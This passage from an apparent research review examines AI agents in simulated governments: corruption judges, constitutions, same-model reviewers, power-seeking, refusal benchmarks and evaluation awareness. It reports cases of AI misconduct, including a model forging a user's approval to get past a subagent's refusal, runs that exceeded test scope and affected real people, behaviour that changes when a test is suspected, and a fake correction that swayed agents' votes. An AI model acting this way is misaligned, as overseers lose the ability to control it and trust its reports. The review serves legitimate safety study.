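Because the votes change this much, it is risky to describe a model as democratic, selfish or protective of minorities based on one prompt. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changes as small as labelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

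Models' political opinions also shift, though less sharply. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about contested issues in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, changing only politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The change reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 4.2% for closed ones. Models also moved towards a user's stated ideology.

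In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026), nine models answered questions on 24 issues under five prompting methods, which included opposing arguments and other languages. Their stance stayed the same in 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue. Some positions seem quite firm, since no method changed any model's position on whether the blockade of Qatar was justified or whether Palestinians are oppressed.

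An agent can change its vote without changing its values. One that accepts expulsion under fatal scarcity but not under abundance may be consistently following the principle that sacrifice is worthwhile only when it saves someone. Claude Haiku 4.5's votes in the replay are harder to explain this way. It approved the deferred expulsion on all 60 ballots and the immediate one on none, even though a third of each set described fatal scarcity. GPT-5.4 Nano rejected nearly all of both, so some differences between models persist across some changes of wording. However, the two notes on duty and self-interest overrode most of these differences. Under fatal scarcity, every model accepted its own removal on at least 70% of ballots with the note on duty and on at most 10% with the note on self-interest.

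Whoever controls the information on a ballot may have more power than any voter. In a small exploratory test, Rehm searched for a message that would persuade Qwen 3.5 Flash to expel an agent from a lake with plenty of fish. The most effective message was a fake official correction, which falsely claimed that the lake could not feed everyone, that the victim had consented and that support would follow. Approval rose from 3 of 40 ballots to 37, and in 33 of those 37 the agent still reported an ethical concern.

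## Whether checks designed by people restrain agents in office

The agents on Rehm's lake could vote a law down, but no court or auditor could stop the majority once it had voted. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) staffed whole governments with agents, with courts and auditors in place from the start, and counted how many simulations contained corruption.

Each agent plays an institution, such as the Treasury or the central bank. Every agent in a run uses the same model. The agents act by writing text, and a program called the Game Master passes on their messages, works out the results and updates the shared state of the world.

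### Three sets of offices

Vedanta and Kumaraguru call their three templates "us_federal", "communist" and "socialist", but warn that none represents a real country. The offices in each template are more informative than its label.

| Template | Agents | Executive | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated branches ("us_federal") | 28 | President, 15 departments, independent regulators | Senate, House, budget office, audit office, two levels of courts |
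| Central committee ("communist") | 21 | General Secretary, Politburo, Central Committee, planning authority | An assembly that mainly coordinates; national courts |
| Elected cabinet ("socialist") | 23 | Prime minister, president, cabinet | Parliament, constitutional court, electoral commission |

The next table gives the share of runs with at least one governance failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The intervals are wide because each combination of model and template had only 8 to 12 runs.

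| Model | Separated branches | Central committee | Elected cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% (44–98) | 40% (12–74) | 10% (0–45) |
| GPT-5-mini | 75% (43–95) | 87.5% (47–100) | 30% (7–65) |

The government with the longest list of formal checks did worst with Claude, and with GPT-5-mini it did only slightly better than the central committee. These results suggest that copying the American constitution would not restrain agents well, though they depend heavily on what the study counted as a failure.

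### What the judge flagged

A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the transcripts in 28,112 segments. It scored each segment from 0 to 5 on abuse of entrusted power, private benefit, concealment and harm to institutions. A run failed if, in at least one segment, the model detected corruption with at least 70% confidence and the weighted score reached 3.

Because a single flagged segment is enough to fail a run, the run-level rates are sensitive to false alarms. The 180 runs average about 156 segments each. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of clean segments, about 79% of honest runs would count as failures. Vedanta and Kumaraguru checked the judge against people on 200 segments. People agreed with 82% of its flags, and it found 74% of the segments that people considered corrupt. They conclude that their rates are, if anything, too low. That may be true of segments, but a run with many corrupt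 segments still counts if the judge misses some, whereas an honest run fails after one false alarm, which is more likely in a longer transcript.

It is also unclear whether the agents committed the corruption the judge found or only reported it. One example of bribery in the judge's instructions is a report that fuel smugglers are paying off transport officers. Another describes communications between companies that suggest they are coordinating. An honest interior ministry or competition regulator could have written either. The template with separated branches has an audit office and several regulators whose job is to write about wrongdoing, so their reports could partly explain its high rate. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by recording who committed each flagged act and who reported it.

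The overseers may also have had little power. The Game Master applied a consent check that prevented any agent from unilaterally forcing another to act. A court that cannot make a president comply with its rulings is a weak check. The experiment therefore compares governments that differ more in which overseers they have than in how much power those overseers have to stop someone.

### Structure or model

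Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, unless the model is "saturated", meaning it fails almost regardless of structure. They also tested four small Qwen models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. Whether the average failure rates support the conclusion depends on which models one includes.

| Models included | Gap between best and worst template | Gap between best and worst model |
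|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini | 57.5 points | 20.8 points |
| Those two and Qwen 0.8B | 45.0 points | 43.3 points |
| All six | 20.8 points | 56.7 points |

The comparison is flawed because six models have more room to differ than two, and a model that fails in every run cannot show any effect of structure. Still, structure clearly matters more only when the Qwen models are excluded.

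The best-supported finding is that Claude failed less often under the elected cabinet (one run in ten) than under separated branches (eight in ten). A gap that large would arise by chance about 0.5% of the time. The gap between separated branches and the central committee, which had four failures, could easily be chance. The worst template also differed between the two models, which counts against a claim that structure determines the outcome.

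The explanation for saturation is weaker. Vedanta and Kumaraguru suggest that sufficiently capable models overwhelm weak constraints, because failures generally rose with size among the smaller Qwen models and Qwen 4B failed every time. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini are far more capable than Qwen 4B and failed much less. Qwen 9B, the largest of the family, also did better than Qwen 4B on some measures. Under the elected cabinet, for example, it had severe corruption in half its runs, while Qwen 4B had it in all of them. Differences in training might explain these results better than capability does.

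To test whether political words caused the pattern, the researchers removed the three labels and reran the simulation with GPT-5-mini. They report a similar pattern but give no rates. They do not mention removing names such as "Politburo" and "Supreme Court", which would give a model much the same information as the labels.

Vedanta and Kumaraguru also built some light safeguards. One was a charter placed in the agents' memory: "No bribes. Disclose conflicts. Cite rules. No collusion." The others were switches that blocked private messages or transfers of money and logged any attempt. Agents could ignore the charter but could not get past the switches. According to the abstract, such safeguards reduced risk in some settings but did not reliably prevent severe failures. However, the table meant to compare them marks every row as not run, and the paper does not report failure rates with and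 without any given safeguard, so readers have no figures to judge the claim by.

### A charter and a mediator

In Srinivasan and Patapati's simulated country, the Power-Preservation Index halved when there was a charter and halved again when an AI mediator also guided the debate.

The program behind the index uses fixed rules to sort self-serving language into eight categories and gives more weight to severe cases. Such a program may not reliably distinguish a legislator who demands emergency powers from one who warns against them.

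The charter and the index also overlap. The charter tells legislators to give the opposition access to the agenda and to avoid procedural tricks that favour incumbents, and the index counts proposals to do the opposite.

The character descriptions push the agents in the other direction. One legislator, Chen Chen, is described as calling for "temporary" authoritarian measures under pressure. In the first session Chen proposes a moderate anti-corruption bill, and by the ninth is demanding mandatory compliance enforced by federal committees. Srinivasan and Patapati present this as a psychological decline under stress, but the behavior was also written into Chen's description.

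The charter included some limits beyond the prompt. Changes to procedure needed a supermajority, and the program could veto actions that violated the principles. These limits might have worked, but the experiment never separates their effect from that of the written instructions.

The mediator produced a more concrete change by collecting the legislators' positions on a budget crisis and writing a single compromise with a temporary tax, independent audits and an expiry date. With both the charter and the mediator, the legislature enacted an average of nine policies, compared with two under weak rules and open debate. But an agent that drafts the compromise has considerable influence, and the design gives the legislators no way to dismiss it.

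The published records raise further doubts. The configuration file lists one random seed for each combination of institutions, although the results are averages over several. The debate presented as an example of the charter with mediation comes from a run labelled in its file name as having the minimal charter.

Elections took place in sessions 5 and 10. Session 10 was the last, so the winners of the second election never governed. Srinivasan and Patapati report no effect of either election on the index or on policy. The elections therefore don't show whether the prospect of losing office restrained anyone.

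Agents behave differently when an office carries real power, so an experiment in which elections decide nothing could miss these differences. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, ran twelve societies of six agents with the same campaigns and votes. In half of them, the winner assigned scarce paid work. In the other half, the winner had only a title, and the program assigned the work at random. Agents promised one another access to work ten times when the office controlled it and never when it did not. Real power also led winners to assign themselves more work and made the societies more unequal, although there were fewer days when no work was assigned.

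### Laws by agents, judgement by people

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a much stricter division of powers, so far only as a design, for agents that belong to different owners and do business with one another online. Agents write the laws, software carries them out, and people judge disputes. The laws are smart contracts, which are programs that are stored on a shared public ledger and run automatically. Ruan and Zhang argue that anyone can inspect the code an agent has voted for, even though nobody can reliably inspect the agent's reasoning.

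A law about how to divide up a piece of work goes through these steps:

1. At least five agents sponsor a proposal.
2. An official agent publishes data on past performance, and the members hold a straw poll and debate for up to three rounds.
3. Members rank all the options. If at least 60% take part, the option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons passes.
4. Software rejects the law if it breaks the constitution, for example by exceeding the budget.
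5. Another official agent fills in a standard contract, and software confirms that it matches what the members approved.

Agents then bid for the work. Software records what they do and can freeze anything suspicious. A panel of at least five people can lift or impose a freeze, punish an agent or amend the constitution. Penalties include seizing part of the agent's deposit, so its human owner loses money.

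Agents in AgentCity have authority at the second level, where they make ordinary rules, while people keep authority at the third. Agents cannot vote to change the constitution or the rules for judging their performance. This should prevent agents in office from using lawful means to expand their power, as intended. It also means that their obedience would be little evidence of what agents do when they can change the rules that restrain them.

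Ruan and Zhang acknowledge several weaknesses. They assume that the official agents, which register members, chair debates, supply evidence and write contracts, can be trusted. These agents have no vote, but the one supplying evidence could sway every voter, much as the fake official correction did in Rehm's test. No defence remains if the human panel fails while most of the agents are hostile. A company that supplies a corrupted model could compromise every agent running on it at once, including those that repeat one another's work to catch mistakes.

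The planned main experiment would run 200 agents for 200 rounds under four levels of governance, from none to the full system. Ruan and Zhang stated in advance which results would count against them. For example, if fewer than 20% of eligible agents took part in making laws, they would treat it as a sign that a minority had captured the legislature. At round 100 they would add 15 hostile agents, five of which would submit identical rankings. They acknowledge that such a bloc is the easiest kind to detect. A program with fixed rules would stand in for the human panel, so the experiment would not show how well people judge, even if it succeeded.

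When Ruan and Zhang published the plan in April 2026, they had not yet chosen the main model, and no results seem to have appeared since. The nearest tested case is still the lake in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*

### Rules chosen by a search

People can also leave the choice of rules to an automated search. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) used one to choose rules for six agents on a small grid. Two teams of three gathered wood, stone and gems for building projects over 40 turns. Every ten turns, a program called the Overseer eliminated the agent that had contributed least.

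The researchers scored each society as 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict, with each measure ranging from 0 to 1. Because the Overseer always removed four of the six agents, the highest possible score was 0.6. For up to 30 rounds, a language model proposed changes to the rules, the simulation scored each version twice, and the search built on the better ones.

| Rules | Score | Projects completed | Share of actions spent on talk |
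|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 0.000 | 26% | 10.2% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Found by the search | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The winning constitution has seven rules in order of priority. The first is to deposit needed resources immediately. Agents with vaguer rules often spent a turn announcing their plans when they could have delivered what they were carrying. Kumar and colleagues argue that specific rules make agents predictable, so they have less need to talk.

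The search had a large advantage over Claude because it could test rules repeatedly, using the scores, while Claude wrote its rules once. The paper describes Claude as knowing the objective, but Claude's prompt describes a game with "no explicit winner" in which the projects may or may not be finished. The comparison shows that trial and error helps, which is not very surprising, but it isn't evidence that Claude is bad at writing constitutions.

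All seven rules concern everyday conduct, and none creates an office, an appeal or a limit on the Overseer. The search could have done little about the Overseer anyway, because the program fixed its behaviour. The search also favoured rules that raised its score, which rewarded finished buildings. To discover checks on rulers, a search would need a ruler that can do damage and a score that falls when the ruler does damage.

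The drop in talk might even be harmful in such a society. Weingast argued that subjects can restrain a ruler only if they expect one another to act. Agents that spend less than 1% of their actions on communication would struggle to warn each other that the ruler had started taking their deposits.

### When every office runs on one model

In the corruption study, the same model played the president, the auditors and the courts. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) notes that agents drafting laws and agents judging cases may share a base model, and so its values and ways of reasoning. Kolt warns of a "legal monoculture", in which one model's quirks spread through the whole legal system. An agent could also write lenient rules for its own activities or those of other agents.

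A second reviewer helps less when it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each of two AI reviewers misses the flaw in one bad law out of five. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the flaw in 4% of bad laws. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss it in 12%. If they always make the same mistakes, both will miss it in 20%, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

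Copies can still be useful to each other if their offices give them different information and tasks. A judge that sees only the law and the constitution has not followed the reasoning that persuaded the drafter, so it may notice something the drafter missed, even if the two have identical weights. Kolt also mentions in a footnote that AI agents might produce more consistent law, which could strengthen the rule of law.

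The office must also have the power to stop something. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank where a second clerk who can also make payments does not stop the first from paying out money alone, but one who has to approve every payment does. Chen and colleagues found that adding a required AI reviewer to Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, raised the average number of participants needed for an action from 1.86 to 2.84 in its default mode. So one model can hold a real veto over another. But the measure only counts the participants whose consent the system requires, so a reviewer that approves everything counts as much as a careful one.

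Nobody seems to have measured how well a court restrains a ruler when both are copies of the same model. The closest evidence comes from agents checking each other's work, mostly computer code. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation logged as written by Claude Opus 4.6. A fresh session of Opus 4.6 found errors about as well as GPT-5.4 did, with no significant difference. Together, one review by each model caught 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus 4.6 caught 42.7%.

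The pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. This weakens the evidence for mixed courts. Song's records of the same-model reviews also lack the model's original output, and Song excluded one set because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files.

Using a different model as the reviewer can make results worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), a second copy of Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 3 of the first copy's failed programs and broke 3 that worked. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 and broke 13. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, it repaired 26 and broke 5. A court run by a weaker model from another company might similarly overturn more good laws than bad ones.

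Different models also share some errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a benchmark question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on another. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Mixing models from different companies therefore probably helps less as the models improve.

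Some reviewers are too lenient or too strict. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models matched pairs of correct and incorrect programs. Seven models, including all four Claude models, accepted between 77% and 95% of the incorrect programs. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. Each model reviewed work by all ten, so models trusting copies of themselves can't fully explain the poor results. A court as lenient as the first seven models would let most abuses through, while one as strict as the GPT models would make it difficult to govern at all.

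These experiments concern honest mistakes, and no reviewer had to oppose an agent with power over it. The worry about copies is consistent with the same-model groups that never replaced a manager and with the similar behaviour of competing centres in the delegation game, but neither result establishes it, because both have other explanations.

A check also works only if an agent is willing to use it. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) exposed agents to a message from a peer that was cheating. Two Claude models never cheated, and they told the human user about the peer in most of their final reports. Each of the other models did so in at most 20% of its reports. Only two agents confronted the peer. A government made up entirely of agents would have no user to report to, so even the models most willing to object might object less.

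## What the behaviour shows about power-seeking and deference

A court of agents that lets a ruler's abuse pass may want the ruler to stay in power. It may also be earning what its prompt rewards, acting like the timid courts in its training text, or going along with the other agents. The court's decision would read the same in each case, and what kings, managers and wardens do is just as ambiguous. There are four main explanations for an agent's conduct in a governing role:

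- **It seeks control.** The agent gains or keeps power beyond what its task needs.
- **It pursues its assigned payoff.** The prompt asks for income or fish, and the agent does whatever seems to bring in the most.
- **It imitates.** The agent acts as people in its position act in the texts it learned from, or as its developer trained it to act. A greedy storybook king and a chairperson who calls a vote out of habit both belong here.
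- **It follows cues.** The agent does what the experimenter's wording or its peers' conduct seems to call for.

An agent can pursue a payoff and seek control at the same time. A warden that takes a larger catch because its prompt rewards income is pursuing a payoff, and if it also abolishes elections that never threatened its income, it is seeking control.

Trained democratic norms deserve more credit than the word "imitation" suggests. If training makes a warden hold elections reliably, even when it expects to lose, it doesn't matter to the fishers that the warden learned the habit from text. People learn democratic habits too. But the warden's habit may fail in situations that don't resemble its training.

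### The case that control helps with most goals

A warden that wants only to keep the lake full of fish will do better if nobody can replace it with one that allows overfishing. A warden that wants a high income or fair quotas also does better by staying in office. These are examples of instrumental convergence, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. Some aims, such as acquiring resources, help with so many different goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of this mathematically. In their model, keeping options open helps with most possible goals, and being shut down removes all of an agent's options.

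Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's statement conflates two claims: that power would help agents achieve their goals, and that agents will therefore pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. An agent with several goals may turn down power for similar reasons. Many people want a salary but very few try to rule the world, so the argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity needs a much stronger claim than that agents will pursue some power.

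A common reply is that training may produce agents without such scruples. Thorstad describes a system rewarded for leaving few tomatoes visibly dry, which learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad considers these systems too simple to be much evidence about language models, which understand what people mean. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

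That answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can describe the right choice and still fail to make it, as GPT-4o-mini's kings did in SovSim. The same example also counts against a simple version of instrumental convergence, because an agent that destroys a resource it needs for eleven more months is not reliably pursuing what would help it.

The theory is a good reason to look for power-seeking, but it can't be used to predict how often agents will show it. *SysAdmin* (2026) tried to measure this by giving models access to a computer system and having them complete 2,800 tasks. A language model judge flagged some cases as power-seeking, and people agreed with 40 and rejected 11. Power-seeking was therefore rare, at 1.4% of tasks. The rate might be quite different for an agent that governs other agents, because a system administrator has no subjects.

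### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can separate the explanations by changing one feature of an experiment at a time. The table gives the most likely response to each change.

| Change | Seeks control | Pursues its payoff | Imitates | Follows cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office stops paying | Keeps the office | Gives it up | Does what is usual for the role | Little change |
| Titles and hints disappear | Little change | Little change | Role-play fades, trained norms remain | Large change |
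| The agent believes nobody is watching | Takes more | Little change | Little change | Stops doing what the observer seemed to want |
| The agent can extend or end its term | Extends it | Does whichever pays more | Does whichever is customary | Does whichever the prompt points to |

Pay is the most useful thing to change, because only a control-seeking agent has a strong reason to keep an office that earns it nothing. But the pay has to stop permanently, since a patient payoff-seeking agent would keep an unpaid office if it expected the pay to resume.

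Existing experiments have made some of these changes, mostly one at a time. In the Hierarchical Game and in Zhang and Shang's societies, agents offered fewer deals when the office was worth less, which supports the payoff explanation. Renaming SovSim's king did not change how GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini ruled, which is evidence against the role-play explanation for those two models. Wording had large effects on Rehm's ballots, which supports the cue explanation. No published experiment seems to have compared a ruling agent told that people would read its log with one told that nobody would.

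### Which explanations remain open

In the next table, an explanation counts as open if it could account for the main behaviour and the study design does not rule it out.

| Experiment | What agents could change | What agents were to aim for | Explanations still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Leviathan* | Who submits to whom, permanently | Survival, as a self-centred agent without ethical restraint | Payoff, imitation, cues |
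| Delegation game | Whom to follow and whom to exploit | The highest payoff for oneself | Control, payoff, cues |
| SovSim | How much to take and, in one version, what to announce | No stated goal, but a formula for monthly income | Payoff, cues; imitation for most models |
| Hierarchical Game | Contributions, punishments and votes | The highest earnings for oneself | Payoff, cues |
| Elected leaders on the lake | Who leads, with no power to bind | An assigned attitude for each candidate | Cues |
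| Emergence World | Any rule, with seven votes out of ten | Staying alive, plus a goal for each character | Payoff, imitation, cues |
| GovSim-SelfGovern | Catch limits, money and membership | Staying fed; some test ballots added duty or self-interest | Payoff, imitation, cues |
| GovSim-SelfGovern with a dictator | The same, without a vote | Staying fed | All four |
| *Democracy-in-Silico* | Policies, but not the elections | The hidden agendas of assigned characters | Imitation, cues |
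| Corruption study by Vedanta and Kumaraguru | Messages, and requests that others could refuse | Carrying out an office | Control, imitation, cues |

Control-seeking is missing from most rows because the agents had little control to gain. It remains possible in the other three only because nothing rules it out. In the delegation game, a centre would behave much the same whether it enjoyed power or wanted points.

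Counting how many agents want an office also would not show how they would use it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found the models Luna and Sol about equally willing to lead, but they agreed on whether to exploit in only 66% of matched decisions.

### Deference to agents, rules and people

Deference means accepting limits set by others, and it matters who sets them. An agent can accept the votes of fellow agents, obey a written rule or follow the instructions of the people responsible for it, but doing one of these does not guarantee that it will do the others.

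Deferring to other agents can be dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes tests by the nonprofit Meridian Labs and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The testers found one clear case in which the model did something seriously concerning that could have compromised AI safety measures. The model was following another AI system's instructions rather than acting on its own initiative.

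Written rules are harder to interpret, because a model may obey a rule only while obeying it has little downside. Vedanta and Kumaraguru point out that developers' training methods improve rule-following in general, but that nobody designed them for agents with formal authority over resources and other agents. Such agents have to follow procedure even when they could do better by ignoring it.

Deference to people has failed in serious ways. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines tests in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left the model's internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Exceeding the scope testers had in mind is less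 serious than defying an order to stop, but it is still a failure to stay within the limits people intended.

A single incident can involve both obeying people and resisting them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a user who told Fable 5.1 to post a code review. Fable 5.1 passed the job to a subagent, which refused because a message from a peer did not count as the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then tried to start another subagent with instructions written in the user's name. In them, it claimed that the user had written the review personally and should not have to confirm again. An automatic permission check blocked the command.

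The subagent was deferring to the user when it resisted the agent directing it. Fable 5.1 forged the user's authority to get its way, although it was trying to carry out the user's request. In another case, it invented a quotation in which the user approved a deletion. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored from internal sessions. In Anthropic's separate audits, Mythos 5.1 bypassed approval steps slightly more often than the earlier Claude Opus 5, but probed the limits of its permissions without a task-related reason slightly less often. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model is overeager to finish tasks rather than always seeking more control. That reading seems fair, because an agent that wanted control for later use would have a reason to probe even when its task didn't require it.

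Suppose the warden creates free elections and always obeys the result. The people running the lake then order it to stop all fishing for a month, and it refuses because the fishers have voted to continue. It is deferring to its voters but resisting human correction. Its respect for elections may even strengthen that resistance, because it can regard the vote as a mandate. The five questions for scoring a ruler mostly concern checks held by members of the society, so this warden could do well on all of them while ignoring the people responsible for it.

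Suppose the operators tell a different warden to abolish the fishers' council and set every quota itself, because the council has been too slow to stop overfishing. The warden centralises power because it was instructed to. To test whether it is also seeking control, the operators could order it to restore the council. A deferential warden would do so, while a control-seeking one would delay, argue or restore a weaker council. The warden's compliance would show very little unless it had some way to resist the order.

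### When people ask for help in seizing power

*The Dictatorship Eval* (Hall, March 2026) tested how five models respond to people who want power. Its 138 scenarios included building a system to identify protest organisers and designing a court reform that secretly ends judicial independence. The requests came at six levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with about half of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

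At the hardest level, Hall asked for small changes to programs whose code made their authoritarian purpose fairly obvious. All five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Language models graded the answers, and Hall had not yet checked the grades against human judgement. Still, the drop from complete resistance to almost none is too large to be explained by slightly unreliable grading.

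Hall also asks whether models should refuse such requests. As models take on more government work, they could become tools of repression if they lack the right values. But a request to "streamline content moderation workflows" might be ordinary administration, and a private company that trains its models to refuse such requests is in effect overruling an elected government. Hall concludes that models should first get better at recognising what they are helping to build, and that democratic institutions should decide what follows.

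Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 includes a measure called "undermining liberal democracy", which covers whether the model willingly helps with coups, self-coups, election tampering, or politically motivated surveillance, censorship or intimidation. One model played the investigator in about 2,600 simulated sessions, and a second model scored Opus 4.8's conduct on several dozen traits, including this one. The second model scored sessions even on traits unrelated to their subject, so a low average is hard to interpret on its own, and the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

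In his newsletter, Free Systems, Hall wrote that Anthropic was using the evaluation to train its models as well as test them, and that Opus 4.8 had improved on it. The card describes only a test and credits Hall's work as its inspiration. The difference matters because a model trained on particular scenarios may learn to recognise them without becoming more cautious elsewhere, which is why Hall wants future scenarios to stay secret.

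Later cards show that progress has not been steady. The September card for Mythos 5.1 uses the same measure and reports that the model cooperated with human misuse slightly more than Opus 5 did. It was also more willing to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. This is worrying because a would-be dictator can easily claim that a ministry has approved a plan. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported worse results than for Opus 5 in longer conversations about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations.

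Better refusals would not stop everyone. Hall argues in Free Systems that the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always find a way around a model's safeguards, so limits on such people have to come from outside the model.

### PowerBench

Hall's scenarios are mostly flagrant abuses. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) studied more ordinary ambitions, such as a promotion that displaces someone else. It has 576 requests in which a user wants power to shift and specifies no illegal means, and 192 control requests that shift nobody's power but that a cautious assistant might decline, such as dark fiction. Each request went once to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones.

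| What the user wants | Refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power that nobody else loses | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power, without gaining any | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| A control request | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabs more often than requests only to weaken someone, and refused requests to weaken someone more often than requests for harmless gains. If the effects of one person gaining and another losing simply added together, the models would refuse about 17.6% of power grabs. They refused 6 percentage points more (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 11.0), so taking power from others seems to make refusal more likely, beyond the separate effects of the gain and the loss.

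Some of the models' reluctance to help with power grabs is general caution. They refused control requests, where no power was at stake, almost as often, and models that refused one kind of request tended to refuse the others too. But models refused power grabs more often when the group losing power was larger, from 13.8% of the time for an individual to 41.3% for a whole society. The control requests showed no such trend.

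American and Chinese models were both also slightly more willing to help weaken people on the American side of a rivalry than people on the Chinese side. This suggests that their objection to concentrated power was not fully consistent, because it depended partly on who was losing power.

In the version most relevant to agent societies, the user claims to be an AI agent. The claim roughly doubled the odds of refusal for all three kinds of power-shifting request and raised them by about 40% for the controls. When it changed a model's answer to a power-shifting request, the new answer was a refusal in 71% to 76% of cases. A ruling agent that needs help from other models might therefore meet more resistance than a human ruler would. But Martorell and colleagues note that this gives agents an incentive to pose as people, much as Fable 5.1 tried to do with its second subagent.

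The paper proposes that models may oppose the entrenchment of power. But a newcomer who takes a rival's job has not entrenched anything, so the results support the narrower claim that models are reluctant to help one party take power from another.

The test also stops at a model's first answer, so a persistent user might get help that the model first refused. The models answered without extended reasoning, and reasoning made refusals less common in a preliminary check of eight models. Many agents in real use reason before acting, so they may refuse less often than the tested models did.

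### Why refusing a dictator is different from ruling well

A model that refuses to help with a coup gives up very little, because it holds no office and the refusal does not conflict with a task it is trying to complete. An agent in power may have to let a rival take over, accept a lower income or abandon a plan it considers good for everyone. Neither PowerBench nor the Dictatorship Eval tests any of these choices.

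Direct requests also differ from executive aggrandizement, in which each step can look innocent. Hall's coding tasks resemble it more closely, because each edit looks routine and only the surrounding program reveals its purpose. The models that were best at refusing direct requests failed these tasks almost as badly as the others. A warden might likewise refuse a direct request to become a dictator but approve each of the steps that would make it one.

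A model that helps a would-be dictator is not necessarily seeking power for itself. DeepSeek may have complied only because a user asked, and a model that obedient might give up its own office just as readily.

Researchers could ask a model to help a human mayor postpone an election because of a mild emergency, then give the same model the mayor's job, the same emergency and the power to postpone. If it refused the human but postponed its own election, its refusals would be a poor guide to how it governs. Anthropic's audits do not quite make this comparison. Anthropic lists situations with several agents among the audits' possible blind spots, because the investigator model plays all the other agents and may not behave as real ones would.

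### Agents that suspect a test

Any of these results may also depend on whether the model thinks it is being tested, and recent models are fairly good at recognising tests. Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Opus 4.8 could tell real work from artificial copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7.

Recognising a test sometimes changes what a model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave models a coding environment with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers one environment and took only a few days, and peralice calls it tentative.

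cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a broader measurement from Anthropic. The company examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its audits and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. The figure was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, Anthropic does not report how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour or in which direction. The effect may have been small in at least one earlier model, since Opus 4.8's behaviour changed only modestly when Anthropic suppressed its internal signs of recognising tests.

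Suspicion can also make behaviour worse, because an agent that believes its surroundings are simulated may conclude that it can do no harm. Anthropic tests for this and found that Mythos 5 was significantly more likely than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 to act dangerously once convinced that it was in a simulation.

Most governance experiments make this problem worse because their scenarios are barely realistic. A SovSim king reads a payoff formula and a list of rules, so it can easily work out that it is playing a game. It may then empty the pool simply to win. A warden that holds elections in an obvious test might likewise be doing what it thinks the examiners want. Neither result is direct evidence of what the agent would do with real authority.

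A better test would place the choice inside ordinary work. For example, a planner agent in a long coding project might find that it can extend its own permissions or remove the reviewer that blocks its changes. Opus 4.8 had more trouble recognising tests built from real coding sessions than fully simulated ones. Researchers would need to prevent real damage, and each safeguard could make the test easier to recognise.

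### How far a term limit should change one's mind

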